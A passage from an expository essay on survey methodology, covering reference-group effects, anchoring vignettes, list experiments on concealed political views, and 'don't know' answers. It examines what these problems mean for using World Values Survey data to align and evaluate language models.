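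Fifteen schools is a small number, adolescents are unusually sensitive to their peers, and self-control isn't a social value. But these results are hard to dismiss as a stereotype, and they suggest a modest effect. Lira and colleagues estimate that having peers one standard deviation above average lowers a student's self-rating by 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Countries may differ more in their norms than schools do.

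The most direct challenge is *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, which compares people's ratings of their own social and economic status with their country's wealth. If people compared themselves only with compatriots, their ratings would be unrelated to national wealth. In three large international datasets, the correlation was strong, and people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher. The paper's first version used the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme.

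This rules out a *w* of 1, at least for status, but not 0.5, because halving every difference between countries leaves the correlation with wealth unchanged. Heine and colleagues never claimed that people judge themselves only by comparison. As with Bratt's trust questions, the finding is more reassuring for rankings than for distributional matching.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also try to measure each respondent's yardstick. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed doing so with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. They used them to study political efficacy, the feeling of having a say in government:

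1. The respondent says how much say she has in getting the government to address issues that interest her, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say).
2. The interviewer describes five people who lack clean drinking water. At the top is Alison, whose neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is going to win. At the bottom is Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and suffers in silence.
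3. The respondent rates each of them on the same scale.
4. The analyst ignores the labels and records only where she placed herself among the five: 1 for below Moses, 2 for level with him, 3 for between him and the next person, and so on up to 11 for above Alison.

If the answers were continuous and free of random error, two vignettes would be enough:

corrected answer = (own answer − rating of Moses) / (rating of Alison − rating of Moses)

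Suppose one woman rates herself 3, Moses 3 and Alison 5, which gives her a corrected answer of 0. Another rates herself 2, Moses 1 and Alison 4, which gives her a corrected answer of 1/3. The second woman's original answer is lower, but her corrected answer is higher because she thinks she has more say than Moses, while the first thinks she has the same amount.

In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in government. Respondents also rated fictional people on the same scale, including Moses, who cannot vote and feels that no one in government cares about his lack of clean drinking water. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say. A standard statistical model put them 0.67 standard deviations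 above the Mexicans. After correction for how respondents rated the fictional people, they were 0.36 below. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses. They were using a lower standard than the Mexicans for what counts as "a little say" or "some say".

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each character's situation in the same way, apart from random error. The second would fail if some respondents thought a vignette was about elections and others thought it was about personal connections.

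In an early test of the vignette correction, King and colleagues compared self-rated eyesight in China and Slovakia with results from an eye chart, on which Chinese respondents did considerably worse. The raw self-ratings showed no difference between the countries, but the corrected ratings agreed with the chart that Chinese respondents had worse sight. However, eyesight is much easier to describe in a vignette than religious devotion is.

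Later tests have gone less well. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition. Both failed between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held mainly in Africa and failed mainly in Asia. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* notes that few studies have tested response consistency, with mixed results. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also says that the assumptions often fail, and tries vignettes that use pictures instead of text.

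Even so, vignettes can warn researchers where people use a scale differently from everyone else, which is a more modest aim than correcting their answers. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool* uses them this way for the left-right scale in nine European countries. The statistical version of the method needs vignette ratings from only some respondents, so a survey organisation could add vignettes to a wave without asking everyone to rate them. The new ratings can't recover the standards people used in past waves.

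### World Values Survey questions by exposure

A simpler remedy is to ask about something countable. Heine and colleagues expect answers such as "at least twice a day" to be more comparable across cultures than "strongly agree". Lira and colleagues cite a study in which students at sought-after charter schools rated their self-control no higher than other students did, but reported more minutes of homework. They add that people must still decide what counts as doing homework.

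The World Values Survey contains questions of both kinds. The sorting below is a judgement based on these studies, and the wordings are shortened.

| Question | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much are you like someone who values tradition? | High | "Very much" has no fixed meaning |
| How important is God in your life? (1 to 10) | High | A devout person in a very devout country may choose 7 |
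| How interested are you in politics? | High | "Very interested" depends on how much others care |
| Is abortion justifiable? (1 to 10) | Moderate | It concerns an act, not the respondent, but a strict society may shift the meaning of the middle steps |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Moderate | Choosing from a list needs no scale, but people may pick what local children seem to lack |
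| How satisfied are you with your life? (1 to 10) | Uncertain | Comparison may change the feeling itself |
| How often do you attend religious services? | Low | The options are frequencies |
| Have you signed a petition? | Low | "Have done" refers to an event, though "might do" does not |

*Relative Income and Subjective Wellbeing* (2018) found, in European and World Values Survey data, that life satisfaction falls as the incomes of similar people rise. It is uncertain whether people become less satisfied or only rate themselves lower by comparison. If a neighbour's new car really makes someone less content, a lower answer is correct. But if someone calls herself less devout only because she has moved to a more devout town, her answer is misleading.

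Questions that are less likely to make people compare themselves with their compatriots have drawbacks. Attendance at services, for example, measures religiosity differently in a faith centred on a weekly gathering than in one centred on a household shrine. A developer who keeps only questions with countable answers gets data that are easier to compare but cover less of what people value.

### Models without compatriots

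A language model told to answer as a typical Japanese citizen has learned from text, much of which describes Japan to outsiders or contrasts it with other countries. Its answer may resemble an expert's judgement, or the answers of the exchange students when they compared themselves with Canadians. The survey target records how people answered with their own neighbours in mind. If the model's answer describes the typical Japanese person as putting the group first and the survey average is middling, the model loses points, although both could be right given the comparison each is based on.

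A model's answers could also be repeating a national stereotype. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) had a model simulate individual respondents to the European Social Survey. On 22 questions, the median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was 0.010 with plain numbered scales and 0.079 when the end points had verbal labels. The paper's benchmark for prediction from demographic characteristics was 0.210. Human self-ratings are most trustworthy for comparing people within a country, but the model captured almost none of the differences between them.

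Comparisons between countries don't yet show which of the two is closer to the truth. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) adapted models to national results from the Global Preferences Survey, a separate study of traits such as patience and reciprocity. It then compared the models' ranking of 16 countries with the World Values Survey's. The rankings correlated at 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77. The two human surveys correlated at only 0.35 across 42 countries.

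Training a model on the survey answers would make its answers match the survey's, but the model would not learn that people in two countries may mean different things when they rate the importance of God as a 7.

A developer could test for this effect before training. If the mismatch comes from respondents using different standards, it should be large for the importance of God and small for attendance at services in the same country. If the model has learned a stereotype of a pious nation, it should exaggerate both. The developer could also put the same questions to the model and a group of bicultural respondents, naming the comparison group in each question, as Heine and colleagues did, so that both sets of answers use the same standard.

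## Experiments on sensitive questions and hidden answers

A respondent can understand a question, know her own opinion and still report a different one, because she wants the interviewer's approval or fears punishment. Survey researchers often call both social desirability bias, but the wish for approval can affect any topic with a respectable answer, in any country, while fear matters mostly on political questions in countries where the authorities punish dissent.

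Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that this kind of misreporting requires four beliefs. Respondents must believe that a particular person or organisation cares about their answer, that it could find out what they said, that they know which answer it prefers, and that giving a different one would harm them. The harm can range from embarrassment to prison.

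People's motives for hiding their views overlap in practice. *Reputational Self-Censorship* (Chen, 2021) uses posts from a Chinese question-and-answer site to study people who withhold political views because they fear the disapproval of fellow citizens, not the state. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) adds that some people misreport to protect their self-image. Promising anonymity does not remove that motive.

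### How a list experiment works

The usual way to look for hidden opinions is the list experiment. In January 2015 the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, showed half of a national sample the names of three politicians and asked how many of them, but not which, they generally supported. The other half saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92:

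share supporting Putin = average count with Putin − average count without him = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

The pollsters randomly assigned respondents to the two lists, so the groups should differ only in whether their list included Putin. Nobody can tell from an answer of "two" whether that respondent supports Putin, but estimated support across the whole sample is 81%. When the pollsters asked directly, 86% said they supported him.

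The list format does not hide the answer of a respondent who supports none of the four politicians, because a count of zero reveals that she doesn't support Putin. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a memo by the researchers who designed the experiment, calculates the worst case. Between 33% and 37% of those who saw Putin's name said they supported exactly one politician. If all of them really supported nobody and were afraid to admit it, Putin's true support would have been only 44 to 47%. The memo considers this implausible, since many of them presumably supported only Putin.

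List experiments are also very imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the other items add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question. With 1,000 respondents, a common size for a national value survey, a list experiment is closer to the truth on average than a direct question only if concealment shifts the direct estimate by more than 5.6 points, according to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

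### Placebo lists in Russia

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, concluded from list experiments in 2015 that Putin's support was about 80% and mostly sincere. When they repeated the experiments between 2020 and 2022, the gaps between direct answers and list estimates were much larger. Taken at face value, the new results showed that many Russians had begun to hide their opposition.

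People may undercount when a list is longer, which methodologists call artificial deflation. To test for this, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, also ran lists that included political figures Russians have little reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

| Politician and date | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
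|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |

Russians are unlikely to feel as much pressure to praise Brezhnev as to praise Putin. In June 2022, Putin's gap was 7 points larger than Castro's, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. A second pair of lists that month, which mixed the politician with everyday statements, produced gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

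Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some concealment. But their early 2021 list estimates of support for Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, were close to the 20 to 22% who supported him openly. If those lists undercounted as the others did, his real support was higher, and some Russians were hiding it.

Deflation doesn't affect every list. PONARS Eurasia reports that a list of personal characteristics produced the correct estimate that 28% of respondents were over 55. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) cites an experiment in which a statement about recent rain produced no significant misreporting either. The problem may be limited to questions about political figures, which are also the ones researchers most want to use the method for.

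### Trust in the Chinese government

In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of Chinese respondents said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. A developer who trains a model to match that figure assumes that the respondents answered sincerely.

The political scientist Wenfang Tang tested for concealment by adding a list experiment to the survey's Chinese interviews of 2012–13. He found almost none, with 92% trusting the central government when asked directly and 88% in the list experiment. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, found more concealment in an online survey of 1,602 people in 2018, shortly after China abolished the presidential term limit. The list figure for the term limit is calculated from the gap they report.

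| | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |

A majority still trusted the central government by either measure. The direct question on the term limit showed a majority in favour. The list estimate fell short of a majority, but its margin of error included one. Nicholson and Huang also asked respondents how much they adjust their behaviour to impress others. Those who adjust it a lot overstated their trust in the central government more, which suggests that many Chinese people consider expressing such trust polite as well as prudent.

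Other estimates are higher. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) put self-censorship in China at 16 to 22 points and found most of it among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang cite 25 points from the 2019 version of that work and 28 points from another online study. Estimates for China therefore range from 4 to 28 points. The spread may partly reflect a change in the political climate after 2013, and partly the difference between face-to-face interviews with a national sample and online panels of younger, better-educated people.

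The Russian placebo results cast doubt on the larger figures. If Chinese respondents undercount the items on politically loaded lists as Russians did, a gap of 13.7 points could arise even if none of them concealed their views. The smaller gap for local government doesn't resolve this doubt, because the margin of error on the 67% was at least 17 points.

### Who respondents think is asking

Another approach, which does not use lists, is to ask respondents who they think sent the interviewer. The African survey network Afrobarometer does this at the end of each interview. Although its interviewers begin by introducing themselves as independent, 38% of respondents in the sixth round believed that the government was behind the survey.

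Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, compares the answers of people who suspected the government was behind the survey with those of people who believed it was independent. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of the first group said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of the second. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the gap was only 4 points. Across 36 countries and more than 140,000 respondents, the difference was large in the more autocratic countries and shrank as democracy increased. In the larger recent rounds, there was no such difference in trust in neighbours and relatives, as expected if fear of the state is the cause. Tannenberg (2022), in *The autocratic bias*, confirmed the pattern with 228,000 respondents in 37 countries.

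Respondents aren't randomly assigned to believe that the government sent the interviewer, and those who believe it may differ from the rest in ways that statistical controls for age, education, poverty and similar factors don't capture. Changes over time make the explanation more convincing. In Kenya, the suspicion made no difference to stated trust in the president in 2003 and 2005, but after the political violence of 2007 and 2008 it was associated with a 12-point rise. But in Sudan, one of the most repressive countries in the data, suspicious respondents were less likely to report high trust in President al-Bashir. The method also can't measure total concealment, because people who accept that a survey is independent may still be careful about what they say.

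In the more autocratic countries, suspicious respondents were also less likely to say that democracy is preferable to any other system. This matters for value surveys because a preference for democracy seems like an abstract value rather than an opinion of a ruler. A survey that asks about both the government and democracy may overstate trust in the government and understate demand for an alternative.

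High approval in an autocracy may still be sincere. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), a review of research on such regimes, cites recent evidence that people falsify their preferences less than scholars commonly assume. *Impact of self censorship on political party support* (2022) adjusted measures of party support in Africa for self-censorship and found that some dominant ruling parties kept a large lead.

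### Attitudes to homosexuality and religion

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on sensitive topics and compared each with a direct question. When asked directly, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 points. The two methods differed little on attitudes to gay men and lesbians. Where researchers expected respondents to exaggerate their tolerance, direct questions measured 1.8 points less tolerance than lists did. Where they expected respondents to hide hostility, direct questions measured 1.0 point less hostility. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, nor is the average difference of about 1 point for religious prejudice. Blair and colleagues say the low figures surprised them.

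These results are the best evidence for the surveys' moral questions, and they count against the general suspicion that people lie about such topics. But list experiments are too imprecise to rule out biases of several percentage points, and an average bias near zero can hide errors that cancel out. Blair and colleagues point out that people are expected to hide racist views in some circles and to flaunt them in others. If 10% of a sample hide their disapproval of homosexuality and another 10% hide their acceptance of it, the total is correct although a fifth of the answers are false.

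The same mechanism would not cancel out in comparisons between countries. If some Swedes conceal disapproval and some Jordanians conceal acceptance, which is a conjecture, each national figure moves towards the local norm and the survey exaggerates the difference between the two countries. A near-zero average over many studies can't exclude this. Prejudice against other faiths also differs from how religious people say they are, which is what the question on the importance of God measures. In a devout society, the approved answer to that question is obvious.

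### Interviewers, bystanders and self-completed questionnaires

People present at an interview may influence answers more than any distant authority does. Blair and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which answers changed with the interviewer's race, gender and perceived religiosity. The evidence on religiosity comes from Lisa Blaydes and Rachel Gillum's 2013 study of interviewers' religious dress in Egypt. Glas and Kostenko (2024), in *We have come a long way and we have a long way*, cite work suggesting that women may slant their answers about gender roles when bystanders are present.

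A national figure on religion or women's rights therefore depends partly on whom the local fieldwork firm employed and who else was at home. Survey teams can reduce the uncertainty cheaply by assigning interviewers at random and recording their dress and gender, and whether anyone else was listening. Analysts could then estimate how much these factors shift the answers, which they can't do for old waves that lack these records.

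Answers can change a good deal when people fill in the questionnaire themselves, without an interviewer. Bratt found that reported trust dropped where surveys did without interviewers during the pandemic, which is consistent with people telling interviewers what sounds agreeable. On a moral question such as abortion, though, the effect could go either way. Respondents may report more acceptance face to face than on paper if they think the interviewer is liberal, and less if they think the interviewer is devout.

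Self-completion doesn't guarantee honesty either. Bursztyn and colleagues include a study of social security fraud that checked answers against official records. Direct questions missed more than half of the fraud, whether respondents answered to an interviewer or on a computer. Respondents who fear the state may also trust a website less than they trust an interviewer.

### Public norms and private opinions

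A defender of survey targets could accept all this and still argue that a language model should match the recorded answers, because a chatbot talks to strangers, much as a respondent talks to an interviewer. If people in a country consider it proper to speak respectfully of religion or the government, a model that voices their private doubts would be rude there. On this view, the survey measures how a considerate person speaks in public, which is a better guide to how a model should speak than a secret ballot would be.

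The argument has some force when people adjust their answers to win approval, because norms of politeness are part of a culture and most people who follow them do so willingly. It is much weaker when people adjust their answers out of fear. Guineans who praise the president because they think the government is running the survey haven't adopted a norm of praising presidents, and a model that copies their answers extends the effects of intimidation.

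Even when the goal is a polite model, survey answers are a poor measure of the norm because they mix sincere answers with polite ones in unknown proportions. Bursztyn and colleagues define the norm as what a respondent believes her peers think one should say, and researchers can ask about that directly. A developer who wants a model to respect local manners would do better to ask that question than to infer the norm from questions about people's own views.

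A model can also discuss the government courteously, as the norm requires, without misreporting how many people have doubts about it. If Nicholson and Huang's estimates are right, about 10% of respondents openly withheld trust from the central government, while about 23% did so when the list hid their individual answers. A model that has learned the 10% figure will mislead users who ask what Chinese people think of the government. It may also lead those who have doubts to believe that fewer people share them than actually do.

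Language models, like people, may answer sensitive questions differently when asked directly. *Hidden Topics* (2026) ran list experiments on models and found such differences in some of them. The paper warns that a model might report higher counts merely because a list is longer, so list experiments on models also need placebo lists. Where the difference is real, a score that compares people's direct answers with a model's may be high because both avoid similar taboo answers.

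### Corrections for a survey target

For some questions in some countries, the survey target may record what is safe to say. Subtracting the average bias would correct this poorly. Blair and colleagues' estimates imply that in half of all settings, the true overstatement of support for an authoritarian regime lies outside the range from 4.5 to 23.9 points. A developer who subtracted the average of 14.2 points everywhere would therefore be wrong by nearly ten points or more about half the time. Subtracting it would also add an error to Ghana's figures, which had hardly any, and would make no sense for questions on homosexuality.

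Even a good list experiment for the right country estimates only the share of people who hold a view, but distributional matching needs the share for every answer option. A developer who knows that 13.7% of respondents moved from distrust to trust still doesn't know how many of them chose "a great deal" and how many "quite a lot". The figure does imply that the dissimilarity index between the recorded and private distributions is at least 0.137, so a model that matched the survey perfectly would be at least that far from what people think.

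Newer methods try to classify individual respondents instead of correcting totals. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) uses patterns across many answers, including data from the WVS, to separate true supporters of a regime, candid non-supporters and people who may be falsifying their preferences. This could identify suspect answers in existing data, but patterns of answers are indirect evidence of private beliefs. Until such methods have been checked against stronger evidence, it is safer to leave questions about rulers, government institutions and the merits of democracy out of the targets for repressive countries. Tannenberg's comparison shows little sign of fear in answers about trust in neighbours from the same interviews.

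## Studies of "don't know" answers and opinions formed on the spot

Some respondents answer questions they have never thought about, and the survey percentages don't separate their answers from those of people who already had an opinion. This problem is different from fear and politeness, which can only distort opinions that people already have.

The classic study, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), used interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by coin toss.

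People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse showed that a simple model could produce this pattern, in which some people hold a firm opinion and never change it while everyone else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate held a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

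If a share *s* of the public has a firm opinion and the rest toss a coin, then:

share on the same side twice = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

For the typical question, 0.65 = *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2, so *s* is 0.30. Seven people in ten would be guessing.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's attitudes are mostly stable and that poor measurement, such as vague questions, makes them look erratic. But Converse had found that people who raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation.

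### Mixed considerations

In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman used telephone interviews with 457 Americans, 360 of whom answered again a month later. The questions were about a guaranteed standard of living, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. Half the sample said what came to mind before answering, and the other half explained their answers afterwards.

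Respondents who spoke before answering made about four substantive comments per question, and even the least informed usually made one or two. This would be unexpected if most people had no attitude at all. Many of the comments conflicted, and across the two interviews, about two-thirds of respondents gave at least one reason on each side.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) turned this into a general account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Their answers may change on another day, or after a different preceding question, because other considerations come to mind. Berinsky objected that this account leaves out the social side of an interview, in which people also choose what to reveal.

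### What a national percentage means on each reading

Suppose a survey finds that 59% of a country favours some policy. On Converse's reading, the figure blends opinions with coin tosses:

recorded share = *s* × (share in favour among people with an opinion) + (1 − *s*) × 50%

Suppose only 30% of respondents in each country hold a real opinion (*s* = 0.30) and the rest guess, splitting evenly between two answers. If 80% of those with an opinion support a statement in one country, the survey records 24 + 35 = 59% support. If 20% do in a second country, it records 6 + 35 = 41%, so a 60-point gap shrinks to 18. In practice, guesses may not split evenly, because acquiescence or the order of the options can tilt them. The survey results are then biased, in addition to understating the difference between countries.

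On Zaller and Feldman's reading, the same 59% could describe a country where 59% of people are always in favour and the rest never are, or one where everybody is torn and would say yes on 59% of occasions. If the same people were interviewed again, everyone in the first country would repeat their answer, but only about 52% (0.59² + 0.41²) would in the second. The WVS draws a new sample for each wave, so its data can't distinguish the two. A model trained on the figure could therefore describe a country as divided when its people are ambivalent.

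How much this matters depends on the topic. Converse found that party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion, and that opinions on jobs and race were more stable than those on foreign aid. This pattern suggests that answers about God or abortion should be firmer than answers about foreign policy, although his comparison included no moral or religious questions. If so, the problem is smaller for the WVS's moral questions than for GlobalOpinionQA, where Durmus and colleagues classify most of the questions under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". One such question is whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own economy.

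### Experiments that offer or withhold "don't know"

People will even give opinions on things that don't exist. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Some were probably guessing from the name what such a law would do, which is closer to Zaller and Feldman's account than to answering at random.

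Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* explains that the center's international surveys have typically not offered a "don't know" option, though respondents could skip a question. People skip much less often online than with an interviewer, so moving a country's survey online may make more people there appear to have opinions.

Pew Research Center tested the effect of a "Not sure" option by offering it to half of an Australian sample on questions about China's universities, military and technology. It ran a similar test on views of world leaders, with the option "Never heard of this person". One American result differed by 11 points depending on whether that option was offered, and the option drew people from both "some confidence" and "not too much confidence". Pew considered the difference relatively small compared with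 the range across the other 23 countries, and doubted that the option would greatly change cross-national conclusions. But an 11-point error in one country's figures is large when the aim is to match that country's distribution of answers.

Methodologists disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, describe the older view, based on traditional interviews, that offering it shrinks the usable sample without improving the answers. They argue that it can have important effects. The opposite approach is to press people who skip a question to answer it. *The effects of interactive requests* cites a representative Dutch survey in which follow-up prompts raised response rates, particularly when no explicit "don't know" was offered. The higher rate doesn't show whether the prompts drew out opinions that lazy respondents already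 held or led people to form new ones.

### "Don't know" in wave 7 of the World Values Survey

Under the wave 7 master questionnaire of the World Values Survey, interviewers should not read out "don't know" and should record it only if the respondent says it. According to the World Values Survey, most countries used interviewers, but the United States combined web and telephone surveys, and Australia and Japan combined web and postal surveys.

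The results can be odd. One agree-disagree question in wave 7 had an extra option, "Hard to say":

| | Egypt | Uruguay | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to say | 5.8% | 13.2% | 31.9% |
| Don't know | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| No answer | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Nearly a third of Americans had no firm view, but almost none of them were recorded as "don't know". An analyst who counted only the "don't know" answers would conclude that Egyptians were less certain than Americans. On another question, where respondents picked items from a list, the "don't know" share was 7.7% in Ukraine and zero in Egypt and Thailand. A share of zero among a thousand or more people seems more likely to reflect a fieldwork habit, such as recording silence as "not mentioned", than a real absence of uncertainty among Egyptians.

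Culture may also affect whether people answer. *Impacts of cultural factors and mode of administration on item nonresponse* found that Europeans left fewer political questions unanswered in countries that score higher on an index of discomfort with uncertainty. Surveys often record more "don't know" answers from people with less schooling and, on political questions, from women, though the gaps can be modest. People also leave questions unanswered out of fear. In *Nonresponse to Politically-Sensitive Questions Across Political Regimes*, Popp (2018) tries to use people's willingness to answer politically sensitive questions in wave 6 as a measure of democracy.

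Most questions get few "don't know" answers. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turned wave 7 of the World Values Survey into a dataset of 239 questions and 93,278 people. It contains 21.5 million answers, out of 22.3 million if everyone had answered every question. Only 3.6% are missing, including answers to questions that were not asked in some countries. A developer who ignores "don't know" answers will usually do little harm, but many people have no view on some questions, and the average doesn't show which ones.

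### How a minority becomes a majority

Take an invented question on which 40% of a country is in favour, 30% is against and 30% has no opinion.

| Treatment of the 30% | In favour | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Drop them | 57% | 43% | – |
| Make them choose, and they toss a coin | 55% | 45% | – |
| Make them choose, and four in five are against | 46% | 54% | – |

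If 30% of a country's respondents answer "don't know", dropping them divides each remaining share by 0.7, so a view held by 40% of respondents rises to 57% and becomes a majority view. The country then looks the same as one where 57% are in favour and nobody is undecided. A model that matched the trimmed figures exactly would still have a dissimilarity index of 0.30 from the full ones.

When analysts drop people who answer "don't know", they assume in effect that these people would have split as everyone else did. Tufts University's *Silent Identities* describes a case where this assumption failed. In the 1992 American election study, over a third of respondents said "don't know" when asked about government efforts to integrate schools. The rest overwhelmingly supported these efforts, but many of those who said "don't know" were hiding opposition, so dropping them greatly overstated support.

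### What AI researchers do with these answers

GlobalOpinionQA keeps many "don't know" answers. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) explains that the file gives a percentage for each answer option in each country. On many questions, one of the options is "don't know" or "DK/Refused", but other questions, such as the one about sex between unmarried adults, list no such option.

Comparisons between models and survey respondents are still unfair when "don't know" answers are kept. On the WVS question about jobs and immigrants, Durmus and colleagues give the model "Don't know" as option F, while most human respondents had to volunteer it. The similarity score also treats "Don't know" like any other answer. If 15% of a country's respondents say they don't know and the model never picks that option, the two distributions differ by at least 15 percentage points, however well the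 model reflects everyone else. Countries with many undecided people will therefore tend to look badly represented for reasons unrelated to their values.

In WorldValuesBench, Zhao and colleagues treat "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data, rescale the remaining answers to run from 0 to 1, and compare distributions by Wasserstein distance. Excluding these answers makes some sense, because no point on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" means "no opinion". *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its test data from WorldValuesBench, so it also lacks these answers.

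The effect is most direct in training. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on WVS distributions after removing options such as "not applicable" and "refuse to answer", saying that people rarely chose them. They don't mention "don't know", but it is absent from their published example, where the shares for the four levels of interest in politics in Andorra add up to exactly 100%. Such training targets contain no examples in which part of the public has no view.

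### Forced choice in language models

Researchers also force models to give opinions. Durmus and colleagues began the model's reply with words to the effect of "If I had to select an option, my answer would be" and then recorded the probability of each answer letter. Cao and colleagues used the same template.

A score based on the answer letters omits the reservations that accompanied the same choices when the model wrote freely. Asked how satisfied it was with democracy in "our country", it chose "somewhat satisfied" and then added that it was an AI assistant with no real opinion on the matter. On sex between unmarried adults, it put 67.3% on "depends on the situation", and its written answer disclaimed any personal moral beliefs.

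In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested how much forcing language models to choose an answer affects their responses to the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on a political map. The models gave substantively different answers when they were free not to choose, and different ones again when they wrote open-ended replies. Their answers also changed with the wording used to force a choice.

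Those models are now old, but a later study found related problems with the WVS. Libovický removed questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably have refused to answer, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". He compared answers given as a bare number with answers given after some written reasoning. When he sampled their replies, three of the four models were closer to American averages if they reasoned before answering. The fourth, EuroLLM, moved away, from a mean squared distance of 0.059 to 0.125, a shift almost as large as the gap between Germany and Iran.

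A forced answer from a model resembles an opinion on the Public Affairs Act in that the question format guarantees an answer whether or not a stable opinion lies behind it. Models may still have consistent leanings, but to find out, a researcher would have to check whether the forced answer also appears in advice or essays the model writes on the same subject.

### Whether abstention belongs in the target

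The first argument for including "don't know" answers is accuracy. If 30% of a country has no view on a trade agreement, a model that describes the country as split 57 to 43 is wrong. Dropping the undecided also gives more weight to people who answer readily, who in many surveys are better educated. And a model that has learned that many people have no opinion on remote subjects may be less likely to invent national positions on them.

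There are good arguments against training a model to match the share of "don't know" answers. The share depends heavily on survey method, as Pew's 11 points and the American "Hard to say" figure illustrate, so a developer would partly be training the model to imitate questionnaire design. Some people who don't answer are concealing an opinion, as in 1992. Abstention is also not a value for a chatbot to copy. A model that answered "don't know" to a random 30% of users would match the distribution perfectly without helping anyone, and one that abstained too often could not be placed on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

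These objections apply to training a model to abstain at the national rate, not to keeping the figure. A developer could record the share with no opinion separately and match the other answers only where that share is small. A simple test of whether it is small enough is whether the range of possible support includes 50%. In the invented country, support could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone undecided is really against, to 70%, if they are all in favour, so the survey doesn't establish which side has the majority. If 57% were in favour and 3% undecided, the range would be only 57% to 60%, and the developer could safely leave out the "don't know" answers.

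## Checks on who is interviewed and how

Survey data include people who answer "don't know" but leave out anyone whose village the interviewers never visited. A developer who uses the data as an alignment target assumes that the people left out think much as their compatriots do.

### How survey teams draw a national sample

Where a country keeps a full population register, researchers can draw names from it. Elsewhere they choose places first and people last. Glas and Kostenko describe the steps that survey teams in Arab countries usually follow:

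1. The team divides the country into strata, such as provinces, and sometimes splits these into urban and rural parts.
2. Within each stratum it picks districts at random, giving bigger districts a proportionally bigger chance, and then picks blocks of about 200 households inside them.
3. An interviewer starts at a random point in the block and follows a set route from house to house, which survey researchers call a random walk.
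4. At each house a rule picks the respondent. It may be the adult with the most recent birthday, or the one indicated by a Kish grid, a table that the interviewer applies to a list of the household's adults.

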